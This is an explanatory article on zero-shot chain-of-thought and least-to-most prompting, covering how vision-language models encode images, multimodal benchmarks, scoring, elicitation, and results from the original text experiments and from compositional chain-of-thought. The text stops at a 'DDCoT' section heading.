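# Zero-shot chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting on multimodal benchmarks

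## Vision-language models, benchmarks and the idea of elicitation

Zero-shot chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting are two ways of wording a request to a language model. A zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In least-to-most prompting, the model splits the question into easier ones and answers them in order. Both methods raised scores on text questions in 2022, and researchers have since tested them on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These tests use multimodal benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images or video with a rule for scoring the answers.

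### How a vision-language model reads an image

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as vectors (lists of numbers). It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. A photograph contains no tokens, so a vision-language model needs extra components to produce them from the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical model into three parts: a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of chain-of-thought in multimodal models, uses much the same division.

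The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector. It then passes the vectors through a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in language models. The transformer mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing half a wheel can reflect the car around it. A much smaller network, the projector, converts the results to the format of the language model's token vectors. These visual tokens go into the language model's input beside the tokens of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the language model in the Qwen2.5-VL models as receiving these vectors in the same way as any other token's vector.

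Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It then averages neighbouring vectors to leave 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of the same size becomes 1,024 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that a small network performs the last step of the reduction by compressing each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. For video, Qwen3-VL also puts a plain-text timestamp before each group of frames.

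The number of tokens limits the detail that reaches the language model, and in some systems it can be adjusted. The encoder of Gemma 4 supports 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate benchmark scores for a maximum of 280. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a search model that uses the same encoder. The model's scores on document images kept rising well beyond 280 tokens, while its scores on images in general began to level off there and its video scores fell as the number of tokens per frame rose from 280 to 560. An evaluator who compares two prompts therefore has to hold the token budget constant to separate the effect of wording from that of resolution.

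Once the visual tokens are in place, the model writes its reply one token at a time. In the notation of *LRCP* (2026), slightly simplified, let V be the visual tokens, Q the tokens of the prompt and question, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the reply Y. The probability of the whole reply is then

p(Y | V, Q) = p(y₁ | V, Q) × p(y₂ | V, Q, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so written reasoning can change the answer that follows it. The visual tokens V, however, stay the same throughout. The model can draw on different visual tokens at different steps, but if the encoder has lost the detail needed to read a digit, writing more text will not restore it. Tools that crop or enlarge part of an image offer a way around this, because the encoder processes the enlarged part as a new image. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL to call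 tools while it works on a visual question.

The model picks its output from a vocabulary of text tokens, so it can only produce text. Even an object's position has to be written out as coordinates in digits. The reasoning is also text, so an ordinary vision-language model solving a geometry problem has to describe in words a line that a person could draw on the figure.

Some systems depart from this design. In some, Vo explains, the visual tokens stay outside the input sequence and extra layers in the language model access them. Others have no separate encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared small models trained with the same compute, and the one without an encoder averaged 39.0 across 16 visual benchmarks, against 44.4 for the one with an encoder. The gap was widest on questions about documents (18.0 against 35.6). Other models, such as Janus-Pro, produce images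 as well as text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Janus-Pro separately from models that produce only text, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6.

### Types of multimodal benchmark

Researchers often sort benchmark questions by what makes them hard. Perception tasks, such as counting, locating or reading, depend mainly on what the model sees. Reasoning tasks require several inferences after the model has perceived the image. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled existing benchmarks to build 12 tasks, six of each type. Most of the sample questions below are theirs, some shortened. The two marked with an asterisk were invented to illustrate their type.

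| Type | Benchmarks | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Super-CLEVR | How many different items are there in the image? | 9 |
| Locating | RefCOCO, RefCOCOg | Where is the "pink shirt"? | A rectangle, as four numbers |
| Reading text | TextVQA, OCRBench | What letter is on the hat? | P |
| General visual question answering | MME, MMStar, MMT-Bench | Which traffic sign is in the image: stop, traffic light, speed limit or crosswalk? | Speed limit |
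| Charts and diagrams | ChartQA, CharXiv, AI2D | In which year do the two lines on the chart cross?* | A year |
| Visual mathematics | MathVerse, MathVista, MATH-Vision | What is the value of x in the figure? | 144 |
| College-level examinations | MMMU | Given a table of baseball hits, what is the probability that a random hit was Babe Ruth's? | 2873/12351 |
| Several images | MUIRBench | Which of these maps shows overlapping regions like those in the first map? | One of the maps |
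| Video | Video-MME, MVBench, LVBench | Which ingredient does the cook add last?* | An ingredient |

The labels "perception" and "reasoning" do not separate questions clearly. In the mathematics question, the figure shows four angles along a straight line, marked x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2. They add up to 180 degrees, so 15x/12 = 180 and x = 144. The fractions appear only in the figure, so a model that misreads one can do the algebra correctly and still get the wrong answer. Jin and colleagues class the baseball question as scientific reasoning, but it only requires finding two totals in a table. They class questions that need outside knowledge as perception, including one that shows a sport and asks for a famous man associated with it. The labels describe a benchmark as a whole and can be wrong about a particular question, which matters when someone claims that a prompt helps "reasoning".

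Models may be able to answer some questions on older benchmarks without the image, either because the wording or answer options give the answer away or because the questions have leaked into training data. Jin and colleagues included MMStar because its designers set out to address both problems.

### How answers become scores

The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Drawing on their work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice questions are simple to score because a program only has to compare letters. However, guessing also earns points, about 25% on average when there are four options. For short open answers, a program looks for a matching word or number, and for longer ones evaluators often have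 a second model judge the reply. For locations, the standard measure is the area that the model's rectangle shares with the correct one, divided by the total area that the two cover together. On RefCOCO, an answer conventionally counts as correct if this ratio is above one half.

A program must first find the answer in the model's output, a step called answer extraction. In the pink-shirt question, the reference answer gives the rectangle's left edge, top edge, width and height. When Jin and colleagues had InternVL3-38B, an open model, reason first, it gave two opposite corners and labelled them. When they had it answer directly, it gave four unlabelled numbers. A scoring program that assumes the wrong convention will mark a well-placed rectangle as a miss. A prompt that produces the expected format more often will therefore score higher, even if the model sees and reasons no better.

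Zhu and colleagues note that evaluators in most studies of multimodal chain-of-thought score only the final answer and treat it as a stand-in for the quality of the reasoning. A right answer gets full marks even if the steps are faulty. A few benchmarks also evaluate the written steps. MME-CoT, for example, measures their quality, robustness and efficiency separately.

### Elicitation, prompt gain and prompt tuning

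Elicitation means getting a model to show in a test what it can already do, without teaching it anything new. People who test models for dangerous abilities often use the word more broadly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts further training as elicitation, and matches the effort to what a motivated bad actor would put in. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers external tools, repeated attempts and groups of models that criticise one another. But every version of the idea includes prompting. AISI names both chain-of-thought and prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, a family that includes least-to-most prompting. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) treats the chance to reason in writing as part of the minimum a model should have in a test.

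The prompt gain is a model's accuracy with a given prompt minus the same model's accuracy on the same questions with direct answering, where it is told to give only its final answer. Jin and colleagues' experiments include examples of written reasoning both helping and hurting. On the angle problem, Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked 168 when it answered directly, but reached the correct answer, 144, when it wrote out the equation first. On a number puzzle, GPT-4o gave the correct answer, 3, when it answered directly, but when it reasoned in writing it tried one pattern after another and finished with 8.

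The prompt gain is the net result of many such changes. If, on 200 questions, a prompt corrects 30 answers and spoils 20, the gain is ten questions, or five percentage points, but that figure alone doesn't show that the prompt altered a quarter of the outcomes. The comparison may also lack a true direct-answer baseline, because reasoning models are trained to reason at length before answering and may do so regardless of the prompt.

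Prompt tuning here means choosing or rewriting the wording of a prompt to raise the score on a particular benchmark. (In machine learning, the term often refers to a different technique, training a set of vectors that stands in for a prompt.) An evaluator who tries a dozen wordings on MathVista and reports the best one has tuned the prompt, and so has one who adds a line about reading axis labels after reviewing the model's mistakes on ChartQA. This is a legitimate practice, but it is hard to know what the higher score means.

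Elicitation matters to an evaluator because a benchmark score is roughly a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, it can do at least that well on them, and a better prompt might show that it can do more. Lucky guesses, memorised answers and questions that reveal their own answers weaken the bound, but failure under one prompt still does not establish inability. Google DeepMind's paper describes the case of a developer that releases a model after little elicitation, after which someone finds a technique that shows the safeguards were insufficient. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would, though that figure covers all the techniques together and is little guide to the effect of prompts alone.

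Fitting a setup too closely to a benchmark leads to the opposite error, overstating what a model can do. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with a simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. The simple setup understated what the model could do. But the best setups for a benchmark often had knowledge of it built in, such as specific prompts for isolating the fault and writing tests, and used more computing time per problem. It is unclear from these two scores how much of the 29-point difference would carry over to other programming work.

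In its guidelines, METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and the fix works for practically every kind of task, as when a model ignores a simple formatting instruction. It calls a failure a "tradeoff" if it is easy to fix for one set of tasks but the fix may harm performance on others. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment. A similar distinction matters for prompts, because a wording that removes a spurious failure reveals something general about the model, while one that makes a tradeoff in favour of one benchmark overstates what the model does elsewhere. In AISI's experience, elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, which suggests that such tradeoffs are not rare. Google DeepMind also acknowledges in its paper that there is no obvious point at which to stop looking for better prompts.

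Two questions remain about zero-shot chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. The first is whether the gains they brought on text also appear on images and video, where the model has to put the visual input into words and the visual tokens stay the same however much text it generates. The second is whether any such gain comes from a general capability that direct answering had hidden or from a prompt that fits a particular test.

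## The two methods and the original experiments with text

Both methods grew out of few-shot chain-of-thought, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in early 2022. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples before the question. Wei's group wrote out the solutions in steps, and large models then answered the new question in steps too. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. But somebody had to write suitable examples for each type of task. Later in 2022, zero-shot chain-of-thought removed the examples, while least-to-most prompting added a second set to show the model how to split a problem up.

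### Zero-shot chain-of-thought

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Their procedure calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by this trigger sentence, which stands where the answer would start, so the model carries on from it and writes out reasoning. The second prompt repeats everything so far, including the reasoning, and adds the opening of a sentence that calls for an answer. For arithmetic the added words are "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". If Q is the question, T the trigger sentence, E the extraction phrase and M(…) whatever the model writes after a given prompt, the two calls are

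R = M(Q, T)

A = M(Q, T, R, E)

where R is the reasoning and A is the text that contains the answer. A short program then takes the first number in A, or the first option letter, or the first "yes" or "no", depending on the type of question.

In one test problem, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolates with six pieces in each and gives five boxes to his brother. After the trigger sentence, the model calculated that he had bought 84 pieces, given away 30 and kept 54. The extraction phrase then prompted it to output "54". For direct answering, Kojima and colleagues left out the first call and put a similar extraction phrase straight after the question, so the model had to give a number immediately.

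The original zero-shot chain-of-thought experiments used 12 datasets and 17 models, which ranged from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The full set of results comes from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The other models were used mainly to study the effect of size.

| Dataset | What the questions involve | Direct answering (%) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) |
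|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic in several steps | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AQUA-RAT | Algebra, multiple choice | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| SingleEq | Simple arithmetic | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub | Simple arithmetic | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| Last Letter | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Coin Flip | Tracking a coin through four turns | 12.8 | 91.4 |
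| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Shuffled Objects | Tracking three objects through swaps | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8 | 64.6 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with implied steps | 12.7 | 54.8 |

The large gains were on tasks that need several reasoning steps. Scores hardly changed on SingleEq and AddSub, which don't need several steps. The StrategyQA gain is an artefact of the phrase used to extract the answer, since direct answering reached 54.3% with a plainer phrase.

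Zero-shot chain-of-thought brought no gain on commonsense questions. One item in CommonsenseQA asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Answering directly, the model gave the reference answer, "child's room". When it reasoned first, its output stated that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and its final answer was "house". Kojima and colleagues found much of this reasoning sensible even when the final answer was wrong, and suggest that the score does not reflect an improvement. The question may instead not have needed step-by-step reasoning, so the extra steps only gave the model a chance to move away from a good answer.

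Small models gained almost nothing from the trigger sentence. On MultiArith, the original GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters scored between 1% and 3% with or without it, while the 175-billion-parameter model rose from 3.3% to 19.0%. The pattern was the same for PaLM on GSM8K, where the 8-billion-parameter version went from 2.1% to 2.4%, the 62-billion version from 7.0% to 10.5% and the 540-billion version from 12.5% to 43.0%. This difference between small and large models is the main reason to call the effect elicitation. The trigger sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so whatever it brings out must already be in the model, and the small models apparently had little to bring out. But size is not the whole explanation. The instruction-trained text-davinci-001 reached 47.8% on MultiArith and its successor 78.7%, both far above the original 175-billion model,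 and OpenAI had not published the size of either.

Kojima and colleagues also read the model's reasoning for a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers on MultiArith. The reasoning was sound in 47 of the 50 correct cases. In the incorrect cases, the model sometimes reached the right answer and kept going. One problem asks how much Adam spent on a ferris wheel ride if he bought 13 tickets at nine dollars each and had four left afterward. The model correctly worked out that the ride cost 81 dollars, then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had paid for all the tickets and answered 36.

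The wording of the trigger also mattered. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 trigger sentences on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Nine encourage reasoning, four discourage it or are misleading, and three are unrelated to it.

| Type | Trigger sentence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Encouraging | First, | 77.3 |
| Encouraging | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
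| Encouraging | Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Encouraging | Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8 |
| Encouraging | Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Encouraging | Let's think | 57.5 |
| Encouraging | Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7 |
| Encouraging | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
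| Misleading | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| Misleading | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 |
| Misleading | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Irrelevant | Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| Irrelevant | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| None | (direct answering) | 17.7 |

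All nine encouraging sentences beat direct answering by at least 28 points, and none of the other sentences beat it by more than about one. So the gain depends on getting the model to write steps, and extra words alone add almost nothing. Accuracy within the encouraging group ranges from 45.7% to 78.7%. The top two differ by only about eight of the 600 questions, which is too few to rank them. But shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered accuracy by 21 points, a drop nobody could have predicted from the meaning of the words.

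Worked examples still did better than the single sentence when they suited the task. With eight such examples, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model examples from CommonsenseQA instead, its MultiArith accuracy was 27.0%, far below what the single sentence achieved. The mismatched examples lowered accuracy less on AQUA-RAT (31.9%, against 39.0% with proper ones), perhaps because CommonsenseQA and AQUA-RAT are both multiple choice, so the examples showed the right form of answer.

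### Least-to-most prompting

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced least-to-most prompting because few-shot chain-of-thought often fails when the question is harder than the worked examples in the prompt. They took the name from educational psychology, where a teacher helps a student learn a skill through a progressive series of prompts.

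Least-to-most prompting has two stages, and in the original form both need worked examples. In the decomposition stage, the prompt shows how to split some sample problems and ends with the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subproblems. In the solving stage, the model receives the subproblems one at a time. Each prompt contains examples of solved subproblems, then the subproblems the model has already answered, with its answers, and then the next subproblem. The final subproblem is the original question or one equivalent to it.

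The clearest illustration is a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a list, joined together. For "think, machine, learning" the answer is "keg". The decomposition example splits this list into three lists, each adding a word: "think", then "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning". The solving examples show how to use an earlier answer. The first finds the last letters of "think" and "machine" and joins them into "ke". The second starts from the fact that "think, machine" gives "ke", finds the "g" at the end of "learning" and adds it to make "keg". If the new list is "think, machine, learning, reasoning", the model already has "keg" when it reaches the full list and only needs to add another "g".

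A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt for the same task uses the same lists, but each list is solved from the beginning. The model names the last letter of every word and then joins them all at once, so the final step gets harder as the list gets longer. In least-to-most prompting, the model repeats a step that stays the same size, but this requires more calls to the model, roughly one for each word.

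Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests on code-davinci-002, another OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Their direct-answering baseline also included examples in the prompt, with answers but no working.

| Task | Few-shot direct answering (%) | Few-shot chain-of-thought (%) | Least-to-most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 8 words | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
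| Last letters, 12 words | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.7 | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| DROP, football passages | 62.7 | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| DROP, other passages | 58.8 | 74.8 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K | 17.1 | 60.9 | 62.4 |

On the last-letter task, the advantage of least-to-most prompting over chain-of-thought grew with the length of the list. To check whether this came simply from a longer prompt, Zhou and colleagues gave chain-of-thought eight examples instead of two. It then reached 38.4% on 12-word lists, compared with 74.0% for least-to-most prompting. Most of the remaining errors in least-to-most prompting were mistakes in joining the letters, such as dropping or doubling one.

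SCAN tests whether a system can combine familiar instructions in new ways. It turns commands into sequences of actions, so that "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump and three looks. In the hardest version, the test commands need longer action sequences than any in the training data. Zhou and colleagues' least-to-most prompt used 8 examples to show how to split a command and 14 to show how to translate the pieces. Accuracy was 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same translation examples but no splitting, so the difference isolates the effect of splitting on this task. Zhou and colleagues chose the translation examples to cover everything that SCAN commands can mean, so the prompt was also very well matched to the benchmark.

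DROP is a benchmark of questions about passages of text. Zhou and colleagues used the questions with numerical answers, and least-to-most prompting beat chain-of-thought by about 8 points on general passages and 14 on football reports. On football reports, chain-of-thought did slightly worse than giving the answer directly.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose much less, from 60.87% to 62.39%. The prompt was simplified, with a single example and both stages in one reply. In the example, Elsa has five apples and Anna has two more than Elsa, and the problem is to find how many they have together. The solution first lists two questions (how many does Anna have, and how many do they have together) and then answers them in turn. The chain-of-thought version has the same solution without the list of questions. The benefit was concentrated in problems that needed at least five steps, where accuracy rose from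 39.07% to 45.23%. On problems with two steps, as in the example, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 74.53%.

Even this gain disappeared when Zhou and colleagues put more effort into both prompts, using several examples from GSM8K's training set. Least-to-most prompting then scored 68.01% and chain-of-thought 68.61%. According to a footnote, an early version of the chain-of-thought prompt scored only 62.77% because one of its four examples mistakenly left out the last step of the solution. That mistake lowered the score by almost six points, several times the difference between the two methods in the main GSM8K comparison.

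### Why splitting helped on some tasks and not others

On GSM8K, few-shot direct answering scored 17.06%. Writing out the working with chain-of-thought prompting added almost 44 points, most of the final score, and the explicit list of subproblems in least-to-most prompting added another 1.5. On SCAN, chain-of-thought added nothing, while splitting the problem into subproblems added 83 points.

The tasks differ in how easy they are to split into subproblems. Any list of words can be shortened by one, and the model produced the growing lists correctly every time. A SCAN command breaks at words such as "and", "after" and "twice". Zhou and colleagues think that most of the DROP problems also split trivially. An arithmetic story is harder to split, because working out which quantity to find first is a large part of solving it. The hard part therefore falls in the first stage, when the model has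 to find the subproblems. Zhou and colleagues report that when a person supplied the right subproblems, the model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem it had previously failed.

Least-to-most prompting was designed for questions harder than the examples in the prompt, and its advantage shrinks when the two are similarly difficult. Both the last-letter results and the GSM8K comparison with better prompts fit this pattern. In the GSM8K comparison, few test problems needed more steps than the examples did.

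The DROP errors show how each stage can fail. When asked how many cities a French commander laid waste to on his way to Constantinople, the model only reworded the question instead of splitting it. In another case, the model split the question correctly but got the first answer wrong. It had to find what share of a town's residents were not of two or more races. The passage gave 2.18% as the share who were, but the model added the figure for a neighbouring category and got 5.82%. Because later steps build on earlier answers, the error carried through to the final step, where the model subtracted 5.82% from 100% and answered 94.18%.

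Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition prompts usually transfer poorly between domains. A prompt that shows how to split arithmetic problems doesn't teach a model to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. They say that each new type of problem needs a new prompt for the best results, and that transfer can be hard even within one domain.

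For anyone who uses the two methods in a test, the most important difference is that the original least-to-most prompts contained knowledge about the benchmark that "Let's think step by step" did not. Kojima and colleagues used that same trigger sentence for all 12 datasets and changed only the extraction phrase to suit the form of the answer. Zhou and colleagues wrote separate examples for every task, and had to understand each task well enough to know how to split it.

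### What these prompts still add on text

The 2022 figures come from models that tended to answer immediately unless prompted otherwise. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made the first large check of how far the results extended. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, they searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering, making 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

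They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same division. Zero-shot chain-of-thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but made little or no difference on most tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. Kojima and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale, and it weakens their suggestion that commonsense reasoning had improved without raising the score.

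To find out why chain-of-thought helps, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which for GSM8K was a short Python program. Then the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or a separate program ran it. On many datasets, having the plan accounted for only a small part of the benefit of chain-of-thought, and working through it in writing accounted for much more. Running the plan with a program did best in most settings. Chain-of-thought seems to help mainly because it lets the model keep track of intermediate results.

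This can be reconciled with the finding that the right subproblems fixed nearly every failure on GSM8K. Written steps may remove most execution errors, leaving mostly problems where the model could not find a plan. Sprague and colleagues left decomposition methods out of their study, so they did not test this explanation.

Models have since learned to write out steps without being told to, which changes how much the trigger sentence can add. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three mid-sized models GSM8K problems, first with no instruction and then with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply. The sentence raised accuracy from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and from 88.6% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B gained much more, rising from 67.3%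 to 81.4%. Because the models were free to reason in the first condition, these gains measure only what the prompt adds and understate the difference between reasoning and direct answering.

One of Llama's replies shows why it had more to gain. On a problem about how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after a spill, Llama first answered "16 liters", then worked through the quantities and reached the correct total of 15, but ended by confirming 16. A prompt that makes the model start with the steps prevents it from giving an answer before it has worked one out.

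Worked examples have lost more of their value than the trigger sentence has. With examples from GSM8K's training set in the prompt, Pushkin and colleagues got at most 74.2% from Mathstral, almost ten points less than with no prompt. They suggest that the examples force a strong model to imitate a style and format that don't suit it. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models and found that examples did not reliably improve on a plain instruction to reason step by step, except in weak or old models such as LLaMA2-7B. In most settings, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the larger Qwen2.5 models. The models did learn the form of the answer from the examples. Common scoring programs took the last number in the reply and missed answers that the model had put in a box, as instructed. Once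 Cheng and colleagues corrected this, the prompt without examples scored higher.

Reasoning models have the least to gain from such prompts. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its o-series models, says the instruction to think step by step is unnecessary and can sometimes make results worse, but it gives no measurements.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested seven open reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems and found that chain-of-thought prompts, with or without examples, raised accuracy in 72% of cases. The trigger sentence alone raised accuracy in 28 of 42 cases. With it, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 42.3% to 75.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

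The low starting scores make these gains hard to interpret. The direct prompt was a bare template with the words "Question" and "Answer", and with it the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning and at other times wrote far too much. On AIME 2024, a high-school competition, the 32-billion-parameter model second-guessed itself an average of 414 times per problem and scored 10%. The prompts may therefore have fixed a setup that kept the models from working normally. One 8-billion-parameter model received a template with the words "User" and "Assistant" instead, and it scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 with the direct prompt. The trigger sentence improved its results on the four easier sets by 0.2 to 19 points but cut its AIME score to 3.3%.

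## Step-by-step prompts designed for images

Suppose a bar chart shows the sales of three shops as 40, 25 and 30, and the question is how much more the two smaller shops sell together than the largest. The smaller shops sell 25 + 30 = 55, so the answer is 55 − 40 = 15. An evaluator could ask a vision-language model this question in three ways.

With direct answering, the prompt consists of the chart, the question and an instruction to give only a number. The model has to produce "15" without first writing down the bar heights or the sum.

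With zero-shot chain-of-thought, the evaluator adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. The model might write that the shops sell 40, 25 and 30, that the two smaller ones sell 55 together, and that 55 − 40 = 15. The evaluator then uses a second prompt to extract the answer, "15".

With least-to-most prompting, the model first lists easier questions, then answers them in order. The questions are how much each shop sells (40, 25 and 30), how much the two smaller shops sell together (55), and how much more that is than the largest shop sells (15).

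Suppose the model misreads the bar of 25 as 35. The smaller shops then seem to sell 35 + 30 = 65, and 65 − 40 = 25, so all three versions give the wrong answer, 25. If the steps are written out, a person can compare the heights with the chart and find the mistake. The model could also look at the bar again at any step, but neither step-by-step prompt tells it to.

Written steps can lower the score on ChartQA, which has many questions of this kind. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 79.2% with step-by-step prompts and 83.4% with direct answering, while InternVL3.5-4B scores 82.3% with step-by-step prompts and 86.3% with direct answering.

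Several groups have therefore designed prompts around the step that the text methods ignore, in which the model puts the picture into words.

### Compositional Chain-of-Thought

*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the tendency of vision-language models to treat an image as a "bag of objects". For example, a model may recognise a table, a laptop and some books but fail to work out that the books are on the laptop.

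Their remedy is to have the model write a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. The method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model receives the image, the question and an instruction to write a scene graph in JSON, a common format for structured data. In the second, it receives the image again, the finished scene graph, a sentence telling it to use both as context, the question, and a phrase that calls for the answer in the right form. In the notation used earlier for zero-shot chain-of-thought, with I for the image, S for the scene-graph instruction and C for the context sentence, the two calls are

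G = M(I, Q, S)

A = M(I, G, C, Q, E)

where the scene graph G takes the place of free reasoning. The first call includes the question because a graph of everything in the picture would contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

For the bar chart, the scene graph would list three bars and their heights. If the model misread a bar, the graph would contain a wrong height, and the second call would start from that error. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that scene graphs are of little use for tasks that depend more on language than vision, such as understanding documents.

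The method was tested on three open models and on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images. Two of the benchmarks, Winoground and WHOOPS!, target the weakness directly. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that differ only in which thing plays which role, as in a bird eating a snake and a snake eating a bird. The group score counts an item only if the model matches both pairs correctly. WHOOPS! has questions about images that defy common sense. SEED-Bench and MMBench are broader tests of perception and reasoning.

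| Model | Prompt | Winoground, group (%) | WHOOPS! (%) | SEED-Bench, images (%) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | No added prompt | 4.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 6.0 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 25.3 |
| | Compositional | 11.5 | 62.9 | 56.9 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | No added prompt | 17.3 | 47.3 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 19.8 | 46.6 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
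| | Compositional | 22.3 | 61.2 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| Sphinx | No added prompt | 16.3 | 50.0 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 21.5 | 60.4 | 70.3 | 65.5 |
| | Compositional | 22.5 | 61.9 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4V | No added prompt | 33.5 | 64.8 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 41.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| | Compositional | 43.3 | 67.8 | 74.0 | 76.3 |

The scene graph gave the best score in every case in the table. But Mitra and colleagues highlight gains over using no added prompt, and the graph contributed little to some of them. GPT-4V gained 9.8 points on Winoground, but it gained 7.5 with "Let's think step by step" alone. Sphinx gained 11.9 points on WHOOPS!, 10.4 of them with that sentence alone. The evidence for the graph itself is strongest for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on WHOOPS!, where the sentence lowered the score and the graph raised it by about 14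 points. The graph made no noticeable difference for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on SEED-Bench.

### DDCoT

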